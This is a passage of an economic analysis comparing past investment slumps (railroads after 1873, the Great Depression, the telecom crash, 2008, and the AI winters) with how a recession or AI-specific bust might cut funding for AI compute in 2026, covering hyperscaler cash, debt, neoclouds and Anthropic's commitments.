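But patent applications are a poor measure of technological progress. In 1951, when the first commercial computers reached buyers, there were a third fewer applications than in 1929. A kitchen gadget counts as much as the transistor, and the total depends heavily on who is filing.

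In the 1920s, about 70% of American patents came from independent inventors, who worked outside firms and resembled today's startup founders. In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022) compared counties that had many bank suspensions with counties in the same state that had few. Independent inventors' patenting fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years. Patenting fell most among young and inexperienced inventors, and low-quality patents declined more than high-quality ones.

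Large firms in the hard-hit counties patented more after the crisis, probably in part because they hired inventors who could no longer afford to work alone. A shortage of money seems to have mattered more than weak demand. Babina and colleagues got similar results with other measures of lost local capital, but not with unemployment or retail sales. They also cite a 2014 study by Nanda and Nicholas that found fairly little harm to firms that owned research laboratories, except in industries that relied heavily on outside finance.

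Babina and colleagues compared counties, so they could not measure how much the Depression reduced invention nationwide. But their findings help explain how patent applications could collapse while companies expanded their research. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2026) reports that research employment in the United States rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) reports that companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year in the preceding decade. He also reports that industry's research spending more than doubled during the 1930s, after adjusting for inflation.

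The timing of the early hiring is uncertain. The 2026 article implies that research staff grew 74% from 1927 to 1933, while the 2003 paper gives 73% for 1929 to 1933. If the earlier starting date is right, companies may have done some of that hiring before the crash. The growth after 1933 is harder to dispute, though by then the economy was recovering.

### How inventive the 1930s were

Field argues that American technology advanced more from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period in the country's history. His main evidence is productivity, measured as output relative to the combined labor and capital used to produce it. In the private economy outside farming, productivity grew 2.3% a year over that period, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.3% from 1941 to 1948.

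The result depends on which end year is used. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, stopped at 1937 and found slower growth than in the 1920s, 1.6% a year against 2.0%. Field objects that 14% of workers were still unemployed in 1937, compared with 3% in 1929, and that idle factories make an economy look less productive than it could be. The closest match to 1929 before the country entered the war was 1941, although unemployment was still about 10%. Military spending had reached about 5% of output by then, which helped put people back to work.

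Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest productivity growth. They covered more industries than Kendrick and accounted for workers' rising education, which explains some of the growth that he had counted as productivity. They estimate that productivity grew 1.86% a year in 1929–1941, a little below the 1.98% of 1948–1960 and the 2.21% of 1960–1973. That is still well above their average of 1.3% for 1899–1941, so even by their estimate productivity grew strongly during the Depression years.

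Productivity can grow quickly even while invention slows, because firms can keep benefiting from older inventions for years. Field lists the switch from steam-era shafts and belts to electric motors among the main causes of the 1930s growth, and factories had made most of that switch in the 1920s. He also credits the roads, bridges, dams and airports that governments built. But several historians' lists of major innovations also peak in the 1930s, and the decade produced nylon, Teflon and working television.

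All this happened while American private investment fell from about $17 billion in 1929 to about $2 billion in 1932. It did not regain its peak until 1941. Manufacturers built about 5.3 million cars and trucks in 1929 and 1.3 million in 1932, and they did not beat the 1929 figure until 1949. But the vehicles kept improving. Field cites a study by Raff and Trajtenberg that treats the 1930s as the last decade of revolutionary improvements in cars with internal combustion engines.

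Some industries made up for the lack of new equipment by using their old equipment better. Railroad productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1929 to 1941, up from 1.6% in the 1920s, although the railroads' stock of capital shrank after 1931. An AI company that could not buy more chips would have the same incentive to get more out of the ones it owned.

### Railroads after the panic of 1873

The railroads had been through a worse investment slump sixty years earlier. They had borrowed heavily to expand after the Civil War, and the panic of 1873 began when Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had committed itself to financing the Northern Pacific Railway, could not sell enough of the railway's bonds and failed. The recession that followed lasted 65 months, longer than any other on NBER's list. *Poor's Manual*, the industry's directory, recorded roughly these lengths of new railroad:

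| Year | Miles built |
|---|---|
| 1871 | 7,400 |
| 1872 | 5,900 |
| 1873 | 4,100 |
| 1874 | 2,100 |
| 1875 | 1,700 |
| 1877 | 2,300 |
| 1879 | 4,800 |
| 1881 | 9,800 |

Railroad construction fell by 77% in four years and did not pass its earlier peak until 1881. The decline began before the panic, so the financial crisis cannot have caused all of it. The network kept growing throughout, from about 70,000 miles of line in 1873 to 93,000 in 1880, because builders still added 1,700 miles in the slowest year.

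Railroad technology also kept improving. The price of steel rails, which last much longer than iron ones, fell from about $120 a ton in 1873 to a little over $40 in 1878, while American mills roughly quadrupled their output. The panic had no visible effect on patent applications, which stayed between 18,000 and 22,000 a year from 1867 to 1880, according to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office. Applications then rose by half in three years. That increase might have come sooner without the slump, but applications had already been flat for six years when the panic began.

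Individual projects fared much worse than the industry. The Northern Pacific ran out of money in 1873, when its line had reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, and it did not complete the line to the Pacific until 1883. A forecast might have been only moderately wrong about the country's total railroad mileage in 1880 but wrong by most of a decade about when trains would run on that line. AI milestones that depend on one company finishing one very large data center carry a similar risk.

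### The telecom crash of 2000–2002

The closest modern parallel to the railroad boom began in 1997, when new technology and new regulation set off a rush to build telephone and internet networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) points out that market forecasts were badly wrong. According to the Richmond Fed, industry officials cited statistics that showed the internet doubling every 90 days, or growing about 17-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by more than 4,000 and the second by eight, so a company that built for the first had almost no chance of filling its cables.

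After the crash, American telephone companies cut their capital spending by about 50% from its 2000 peak, while the industry's debt grew by nearly $1 trillion, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Telecom investment across the OECD countries fell from about $230 billion in 2000, or 4% of all business investment, to $194 billion in 2001, according to Caslon Analytics. American network spending was still below its 2000 peak in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation, according to figures from the trade group USTelecom.

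The damage spread to the rest of the technology industry:

| Measure | Peak | Low point | Fall | Peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US venture capital | $105 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2003) | 81% | About 2018 |
| World chip sales | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 32% | 2004 |
| Chip-making equipment sales | $48 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2002) | 58% | 2017 |

Chips kept improving despite the low spending on equipment. Intel moved its main processors to a new generation of manufacturing technology in early 2002 and again in early 2004, on its usual two-year schedule. Its capital spending fell by half, from $7.3 billion in 2001 to $3.7 billion in 2003, while its research spending rose from $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion. Total research spending by American businesses fell only about 4% in 2002 and soon recovered.

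Surplus fiber made the internet cheaper. Estimates from the time suggest that companies were using only a few percent of the long-distance fiber they had laid. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and an investor later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could make money at low prices. Byrne and Corrado (2015) collected detailed sales records and found that prices also fell rapidly for networking equipment, which sends data through the fiber, just as internet and mobile phone use surged.

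By Odlyzko's estimates, American internet traffic roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, the worst two years of the crash. Users benefited from fiber that investors had lost money on, partly because fiber lasts for decades and engineers can multiply its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

Research held up less well inside the industry that had crashed. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, spent about $3.5 billion on research in its 2001 financial year and $1.5 billion in 2003, a fall of 58%. Part of the drop came from selling businesses, but much of it came from layoffs, because Lucent's customers had stopped buying. Intel could afford to keep its engineers because it sold most of its chips to people who still wanted computers. In a crash centered on AI, the leading AI companies would be in Lucent's position.

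### The financial crisis of 2008–2009

The 2008 crisis started in housing and banking, so technology companies faced a shortage of credit and customers, but there was no particular loss of faith in their products. Sales of chip-making equipment fell 63%, from about $43 billion in 2007 to $16 billion in 2009, an even steeper drop than after 2000. They recovered to nearly $40 billion in 2010 and passed the 2007 level in 2011. Chip sales fell only 11% from 2007 to 2009 and set a record in 2010. American business research spending fell from $291 billion in 2008 to $279 billion in 2010, again about 4%, and passed its earlier level in 2011.

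Google, already one of the largest owners of data centers, cut its capital spending from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, although its revenue grew by about 9%. Its research spending stayed at about $2.8 billion in both years. In 2010 its capital spending rose to $4.0 billion. A healthy company may therefore stop building simply because the future looks uncertain, and it can resume just as quickly.

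Several things made this recovery faster than the one after 2000. Central banks cut interest rates almost to zero, governments spent heavily, and smartphones created a large new market for chips. The industry had also overbuilt less, so it had less unused capacity to fill before new orders made sense.

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had its breakthrough in 2012. AlexNet, a program by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards that sold for around $500 each. The cards went on sale in November 2010, and the contest's image collection, ImageNet, appeared in 2009, in the middle of the slump. Nvidia raised its research spending from about $690 million to $910 million over the two financial years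 to January 2010, while its revenue fell by almost a fifth.

Nobody can say whether the breakthrough would have come earlier without the crisis, but it needed so little money that a lack of funding can hardly have delayed it for long. Video game players had already paid for the development of the chips, and the researchers only had to find a new use for them.

Computing did show one sign of a slowdown. In the Top500 ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the performance of the last-place machine grew by about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by about 55% a year afterwards. Over five years, those rates produce a 25-fold and a ninefold improvement. The financial crisis was probably not the main cause, because the slowdown outlasted the recession by many years and chipmakers had run into physical limits on processor speed by about 2005. The crisis may still have contributed by making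 cautious buyers keep old machines longer.

### When money left AI without a depression

AI has had its own funding collapses, called "AI winters". The two usually listed, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, did not begin because of a failing economy, so they help separate the effect of losing funding from the other effects of a slump.

According to the National Academies, most American government support for AI came from the Defense Department, especially its research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), gives three reasons the field was so vulnerable to a few officials' decisions: a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed expensive computers, and their research had no obvious commercial use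 to attract other sponsors.

US funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical government report in 1966. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a similarly critical report on British AI research, and the US Congress barred ARPA from paying for work without a direct military purpose. ARPA then withdrew about $3 million a year from speech research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Holloway's *The First AI Winter*. A recession began in late 1973, but these decisions were about the value of the research and the military's role in universities.

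Haigh doubts that the 1970s count as an AI winter. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers and enthusiasts rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, when the field was supposedly at its lowest. He suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories, while AI spread to many other universities. His figures measure interest better than they measure research, since new members don't replace canceled grants, but they do show that people kept entering the field after its largest funder had pulled back.

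The second collapse was much deeper, and it followed a boom. In the early 1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of a large Japanese computing project helped persuade governments to spend heavily too, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising self-driving military vehicles among other things.

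The boom ended because the products disappointed. Expert systems needed experts to maintain them, as Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems, and few other companies could afford that. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing. Budget cuts played some part, but a recession did not, since the American economy grew continuously from the end of 1982 to the middle of 1990.

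The field took about 25 years to recover. Haigh reports in a later article in Communications of the ACM that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. He found no evidence that universities stopped teaching AI or that professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers.

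Even so, the ideas that later succeeded survived the winter. Researchers developed neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and the loss of faith in expert systems left more room for alternatives. Computers also became thousands of times more powerful between 1987 and 2012 because offices, households and game players kept buying them, so AI researchers could wait for cheap hardware without having to fund it themselves.

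This long drought suggests that disappointment with a technology can do more lasting damage than a recession. The two could also coincide. Investors who have waited patiently for AI profits might judge the technology more harshly once they were losing money elsewhere, and a slump would make it hard to tell whether poor sales were due to weak products or weak demand.

### Whether the pattern would hold for AI

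In all four economic slumps, investment fell by half or more, while research fell much less or even grew:

| Case | Fall in investment | Peak regained | Research | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads after 1873 | New track: 77% | 1881 | Patent applications flat | Steel rails much cheaper |
| Great Depression | All private investment: almost 90% | 1941 | Patent applications down 37%, company research staff up | Productivity growth at or above the 1920s rate on Field's figures |
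| Telecom crash, 2000–02 | US telecom: about 50% | Not by 2022 | Business research down 4%, Lucent's down 58% | Traffic doubled yearly, chips improved on schedule |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | Chip-making equipment: 63% | 2011 | Business research down 4% | Chips improved on schedule, some supercomputers more slowly |
| AI winter from the late 1980s (no depression) | No comparable figure | Conference attendance: early 2010s | Grants scarcer | Expert systems faded, neural networks advanced |

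These cases are a biased sample, since railroads, cars and the internet are famous because they succeeded. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to investment bubbles. The article suggests that AI may flourish after a crash, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. But a list of important innovations contains few technologies that never recovered from a crash. Expert systems, for example, also had a bubble and never regained their former importance.

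A more specific reason to doubt that AI research would escape as lightly is that it depends on expensive compute. Companies in earlier slumps could protect research because it was cheap compared with factories, tracks or cables, and a laboratory's main expense was its staff. The leading AI companies spend most of their money on compute, and their researchers need much of that compute for experiments. A company that cuts its chip budget therefore cuts its research budget too, even if it keeps every researcher.

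In 2012, deep learning relied on chips that gamers had paid for, but AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips and pay for much of their development. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to design the next generation. Phone and computer makers would still pay for better manufacturing technology, as they did after 2000, so chips would keep improving, though probably more slowly and with designs less suited to AI.

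The amount of equipment in use can still grow when investment falls. The railroad network grew by a third while construction was depressed, and AI companies that halved their purchases would still be adding chips. They could also buy capacity cheaply from bankrupt neoclouds, much as new owners bought Global Crossing's cables. But equipment built before a slump would support AI for less time than it supported the railroads or the internet, because companies typically expect to replace AI chips after about five or six years, while rails and fiber last for decades.

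A slump's effect on AI would depend heavily on whether people still wanted to use AI. Telecom investors lost fortunes, but traffic kept doubling and eventually justified much of what they had built. After buyers lost interest in expert systems, funding did not return for two decades. If AI remained useful enough for customers to keep paying through a slump, its builders would have revenue and a reason to resume building. In that case, a slump would probably slow AI more than earlier slumps slowed computing, but much less than the fall in investment would suggest.

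If progress in AI does depend on investment, counting depressions by their effect on patents is the wrong way to estimate the risk. Investment in a leading technology, or in the equipment to make it, has fallen by half or more at least four times since 1873. That is a rate of about 2.6% a year, roughly five times the 0.5% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume for depressions. The two most recent collapses happened without an American depression. Most such collapses would harm AI less than a depression would, but one could still cause a forecast with only a year or two of slack to fail.

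## How a slump would reach AI funding today

AI companies get their money from borrowing, share sales, customers' payments, governments, and the cash that large technology companies earn. A slump would affect these sources at different speeds. Lenders can stop lending within weeks, while advertising and cloud computing, which earn the large technology companies most of their cash, usually decline more slowly.

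| Source | Rough size in 2026 | Likely effect of a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | $500–570 billion | Falls somewhat, and companies may prefer to save it |
| Bonds and loans | $466 billion by September on one count, over $680 billion by October on another | Costs strong companies more, and weak ones can't get it |
| Share sales | More than $100 billion planned | New listings stop, and lower share prices raise less |
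| Customers' payments | $68 billion a year at Anthropic alone | Grow more slowly or fall |
| Governments | Probably tens of billions of dollars | Depends on politicians, and on oil prices for the Gulf states |

The amounts overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. For example, when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, money from Anthropic's customers becomes part of Amazon's cash.

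### The five sources

The figure for hyperscalers' own cash is an estimate. Ma reports that a handful of them expect to invest about $800 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the year's bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $228–296 billion. If all of that pays for chips and buildings, borrowing covers about a third of the companies' capital spending, and they supply the other $500–570 billion themselves. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) also gives a third, but the article it links to is about a Goldman Sachs prediction for 2027.

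A mild recession might not reduce this cash much, since Google's revenue grew even in 2009. But profits can fall much faster than sales. Meta's revenue fell only 1% in 2022, when the advertising market weakened, but its costs kept rising and its operating profit fell 38%.

The hyperscalers now have little cash to spare. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet also spent $9.1 billion more than it brought in. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) forecasts that the hyperscalers' combined shortfall will peak at about $200 billion in 2027 and disappear by 2029. If they spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, that forecast implies their businesses will generate about $900 billion in cash. A recession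 that cut this cash by a fifth would nearly double the shortfall, to $380 billion, just as lenders became more cautious.

Hyperscalers hardly used the bond market until recently. They sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2021 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. Brill's figures for 2026 add up to about $229 billion: $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. (Brill adds that Microsoft has not borrowed this year, but Ma reported on November 2 that it had raised $25 billion in debt.)

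Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment company Invesco, is fairly relaxed about this debt, some of which Invesco may own. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion.

In a deep recession, lenders would demand much higher interest. In late 2008, American investment-grade companies paid about six percentage points more interest than the government did, and riskier companies paid about twenty points more. In November 2026 the gap for investment-grade companies was less than 0.8 points. If it returned to its 2008 level, $100 billion of new investment-grade bonds would cost about $5 billion a year more in interest, less any savings from a fall in the government's own rate. Amazon could afford that, but a company facing a gap of twenty points would effectively be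 unable to borrow.

Hyperscalers have also made commitments that don't count as debt. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of them at seven large technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. The rest is take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, under which a company covers the loss if equipment is worth less than expected. The total is not directly comparable with debt because it includes payments due many years from now and guarantees that may never cost anything. But a company could not escape these commitments just by halting its own construction.

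Share sales are smaller and less dependable. Ma reports that Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares and that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion from investors. If Meta's share price halved, it would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Private companies might be unable to go public at all. The economist Jay Ritter counted 159 companies that went public in the United States in 2007 and 21 in 2008.

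Lenders and shareholders ultimately depend on customers' payments, which are still small compared with the spending. A recession could raise or lower those payments. Firms cut software budgets when sales fall, and Mills reports that some are already saving money with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But firms also look for ways to replace labor. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) found that employers in the American cities hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession invested more in computers and asked for more skills. AI developers might gain customers in the same way, although customers who choose the cheapest model would contribute little to the cost of developing new ones.

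Government money is probably the smallest source. A 2022 law set aside $39 billion for American chip factories, and in 2025 the Defense Department gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Funds owned by Gulf states have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those states depend on oil and gas revenue, so a worldwide slump would leave them with less to invest.

### Why a neocloud fails first

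A neocloud borrows to buy chips and then rents them out, so it has spent the money before it earns anything. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has $72 billion in liabilities and operates 51 data centers (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). It leases buildings for 15 years or more, but customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sign shorter contracts. If they leave when those end, CoreWeave still owes the rent. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, warned in 2025 that such mismatches were common in data center finance (Hughes, 2026, *Data center financing*).

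A hypothetical neocloud owes $8 billion on its chips and pays its lenders about $2.1 billion a year to clear the debt over five years at 10% interest. If it takes in $3.5 billion a year from customers and spends $1 billion on rent, power and staff, it has $0.4 billion left after paying its lenders. A 20% fall in revenue would leave it $0.3 billion short in the first year. If it had to refinance at 15%, it would have only $0.1 billion left even with normal revenue.

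Amazon's quarterly shortfall of $35 billion is far larger than the neocloud's, but it comes from buying new equipment, while the neocloud has to keep paying for chips it already owns. Amazon could eliminate its shortfall by cutting its capital spending by 45%, or by 56% if a slump also reduced the cash its business generates by a fifth.

Hyperscalers also use neoclouds and developers to limit their risk. If they need less capacity, they can let contracts expire and leave someone else with the building. Van Nieuwerburgh argues in *Data Centers* (2026) that these arrangements increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' flexibility and credit ratings. This protection is incomplete, given the $3 trillion of promises.

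Oracle is in between. It has an established software business, but it ended its 2026 financial year with negative cash flow of $23.7 billion, nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion in future leases, according to Fortune (2026). In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. One more cut would force some funds to sell its bonds.

Spending cuts by the hyperscalers would slow AI progress more than neocloud failures would, even if the hyperscalers survived the slump comfortably. A 45% cut at Amazon would remove about $140 billion of spending a year, roughly twice CoreWeave's total liabilities.

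### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, Mills reports. Nobody issued investment-grade AI bonds in the United States that September, according to 吳 (2026) in *AI債務市場急凍*. The economy and AI companies' sales were still growing, so the drop shows what happens when lenders pull back without a slump.

June was the year's peak, so comparing September with June exaggerates the drop. September issuance was 56% below the January-to-September average of about $52 billion a month. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and expected a recovery by the end of the year, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Its analysts said issuance fell because companies had borrowed early in the year, local opposition and power shortages were holding up data centers, and interest rates had jumped. The nine-month total of $466 billion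 was already more than double the figure for all of 2025.

Weak borrowers suffered most. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week in October, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%. Parekh relays an estimate that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would miss payments. Such estimates usually overstate the danger, because investors also want to be paid for taking the risk. CoreWeave's shares recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang defended the company, a month before he resigned as head of Nvidia.

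Firmus, another cloud company backed by Nvidia, gave up a plan to list its shares at a valuation above $30 billion. SB Energy, which builds data centers mainly for OpenAI, also put its listing on hold. It has yet to complete a data center and needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised. Banks were left holding about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle project in New Mexico, and traders valued those loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. The problem was only partly financial, because lenders worried about construction delays and the project's power supply as well as Oracle's debts.

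The strongest companies were soon borrowing again. Four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, by Moltzen's count. The estimate that EconoTimes published on November 28 put AI debt issuance for 2026 at $599 billion. That estimate may not use the same definitions as the $466 billion for the first nine months. If it does, companies borrowed about $66 billion a month in October and November, nearly three times as much as in September.

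Even strong companies had some trouble. S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative at the end of October, citing the company's negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. Meta's directors thought it wise to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". OpenAI lowered the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors committed only about $11 billion. OpenAI's difficulties also matter to its suppliers SB Energy, Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend on its payments.

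The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, published on October 29, that the planned build-out will not happen, because lenders are growing wary just as local governments are refusing permits. He expects the two together to slow AI investment greatly without stopping it, and thinks this would be good for the economy, since a bubble that deflates slowly does less harm than one that bursts.

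The bond sales that began that day are evidence against the first half of this argument, at least for the largest companies. Spending plans have not shrunk either. Ma reports that the hyperscalers expect to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, and Morgan Stanley forecasts about $1.4 trillion. If Brill's forecast of a $200 billion shortfall is based on spending of about $1.1 trillion, spending $1.4 trillion would mean a shortfall of around $500 billion, which companies might be unable to raise even after announcing such plans.

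Krugman's argument about permits has held up better. According to figures Parekh cites, at least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American capacity credible. Announced budgets are therefore a poor guide to how much companies will build, with or without a slump.

The squeeze was milder than a recession in one important way, because customers kept paying and the hyperscalers' businesses kept growing. But interest rates were rising at the time, with the ten-year US Treasury yield above 5%, whereas in most recessions central banks cut rates, which makes borrowing easier for companies that lenders still trust.

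### Nvidia's sales and Anthropic's commitments

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% came from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*, November 2026). The squeeze had therefore not yet reduced chip purchases. But much of this revenue is capital spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds, so it is not evidence that their spending will pay off. It could also fall quickly. Sales at Cisco, the main supplier of internet equipment in the dot-com boom, were up 66% in the quarter to October 2000, then fell by 30% in a single quarter the following spring.

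Anthropic's results are better evidence, because its revenue comes from people and firms that use AI. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Mills reports that the company took in more cash than it spent that quarter. Both can be true, because some accounting costs involve no cash and some customers pay in advance.

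The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic keeps growing, the commitments secure computing that rivals may struggle to find. But the company would fall far short of being able to pay for them if a slump held revenue at its current level. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure already cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, well over half of that quarter's revenue.

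Anthropic's suppliers would then lose income they have counted on. Nscale, a British neocloud, relies on Microsoft and Anthropic for about 85% of its contracts, and SB Energy expects most of its $430 billion in contracted revenue from OpenAI. A supplier can borrow against such a contract, but the contract is only as reliable as the customer. Some contracts also let the customer withdraw under certain conditions. According to Parekh, Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule.

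It is unclear how much of the $895 billion Anthropic could cancel or postpone in a slump. The more it could cancel or postpone, the safer it would be, but the more its suppliers would lose. Large customers usually renegotiate when they cannot pay, because a supplier with an empty data center would rather be paid less than get nothing.

### What would soften the fall

Existing data centers would mostly keep running, because they cost far less to run than to build. The chief executive of Nebius, a neocloud, says it needs roughly $250 billion for five gigawatts of capacity, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for one gigawatt costs about $700 million a year, or 1.4% of the cost of building it. Even with staff and repairs, an owner who could rent out the chips for only a fraction of the expected price would lose less by running them than by switching them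 off. If the owner went bankrupt, its lenders would have the same reason to keep the chips running.

This protects AI companies' existing computing capacity until the chips need replacing, but it doesn't protect growth in that capacity. Data centers still under construction lack this protection because they have no income to cover their costs. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned.

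AI developers could also buy or rent bankrupt companies' chips cheaply, which would let a laboratory with a fixed budget run more experiments. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, so such sales may be common even without a recession. Hyperscalers and other companies with cash would probably benefit most, leaving even more of the world's AI compute under the control of a few companies.

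But selling used chips only moves them from one owner to another, and cheap used chips would reduce Nvidia's sales of new ones. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that chip makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers use as security. If prices fell, chip makers would have to pay out on these guarantees while their sales were shrinking.

Governments may decide that AI is too important to national security to let its developers fail. The American government spent about $80 billion rescuing the car industry in 2008 and 2009, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It could also help without choosing which companies to rescue. When credit markets froze in March 2020, the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, and companies could borrow again well before it had bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion.

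A similar promise would do much more for Amazon than for a neocloud with a poor credit rating. A direct rescue would be politically difficult. More than 60% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, according to a poll Parekh cites, and in November 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Governments sometimes change their minds in a crisis, but rescues tend to come with cuts. General Motors, for example, had to close factories as part of its rescue. Officials concerned about security might rescue the leading laboratories and military projects but not most of the planned data centers.

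The sums needed are also far beyond any existing program. Replacing even half of the $230–300 billion that hyperscalers are borrowing in 2026 would cost more in one year than the government spent on the whole car industry rescue. State support therefore seems likely to save particular companies but unlikely to keep the whole build-out on schedule.

China might keep funding AI when American investors stop. Its government can direct banks and state funds toward AI for strategic reasons, and in 2024 it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Krugman describes Chinese models as less powerful than the leading American ones but much cheaper and good enough for many commercial uses, so they might gain customers in a slump. A forecast that someone in the world will reach an AI milestone is therefore safer than a forecast that an American company will.

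China would be only a partial replacement, however. In early 2025 Alibaba, one of its largest cloud companies, planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. It later said it would spend more, but the original sum is less than a quarter of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone. American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips and chip-making machines since 2022, so Chinese companies could not freely buy up the chips of bankrupt American ones. Chinese developers have also learned from American models, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. In a worldwide depression, China's exports would fall too, and its government would face competing demands for money.

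### A bust confined to AI

Investors could abandon AI while the rest of the economy did fairly well. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in 2026 that disappointing returns could suddenly cut off financing and lead to a "protracted investment bust". Its paper *Financing the AI boom*, published that January, had judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

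Such a bust is much more likely than a depression. The chance of a collapse in investment in a leading technology is about 2.6% a year, based on the record since 1873, or about 8% over three years. The central estimate for a depression is 2%. The recent strains in credit markets are a reason to put the current risk of a bust above 8%.

The effects on funding could be similar. The table starts with hyperscalers spending $800 billion, of which $530 billion is their own cash and $270 billion is borrowed. The percentages in the first column are assumptions meant to show which choices matter.

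| Case | Own cash spent | Borrowed | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 plans | $530 billion | $270 billion | $800 billion | – |
| Ordinary recession: cash down 10%, borrowing halves | $477 billion | $135 billion | $612 billion | −24% |
| AI bust: lenders leave, companies spend all their cash | $530 billion | 0 | $530 billion | −34% |
| AI bust: lenders leave, companies spend half their cash | $265 billion | 0 | $265 billion | −67% |
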